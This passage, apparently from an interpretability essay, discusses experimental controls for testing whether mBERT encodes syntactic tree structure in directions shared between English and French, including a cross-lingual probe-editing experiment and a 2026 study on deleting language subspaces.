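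The change might simply make every plural verb more likely. To rule this out, one could repeat the test with "les amis du voisin qui ___ là" ("the friends of the neighbour who ___ there"), where connecting the clause to the neighbour should instead favour "est". Another control, which Riemenschneider and Frank used in their arithmetic experiment, would be to move the vectors within a random subspace of the same size.

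Deleting the English subspace and measuring how much worse the model performs in French would give a result that is harder to interpret, though the experiment would be easier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the effect of deleting subspaces that appear to encode which language a model is using, and found that a linear classifier could still identify the language afterwards. A subspace's prominence in the geometry also did not predict how much it affected behaviour.

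No published study appears to have used a probe trained on one language to edit a model's representation of a sentence's tree in another. If edits made with an English probe could change the verb mBERT predicts in a French sentence about as well as edits made with a French probe, mBERT would be using tree directions that the two languages share. If only the French probe worked, the directions that let the English probe read French trees would have little influence on how mBERT completes French sentences.
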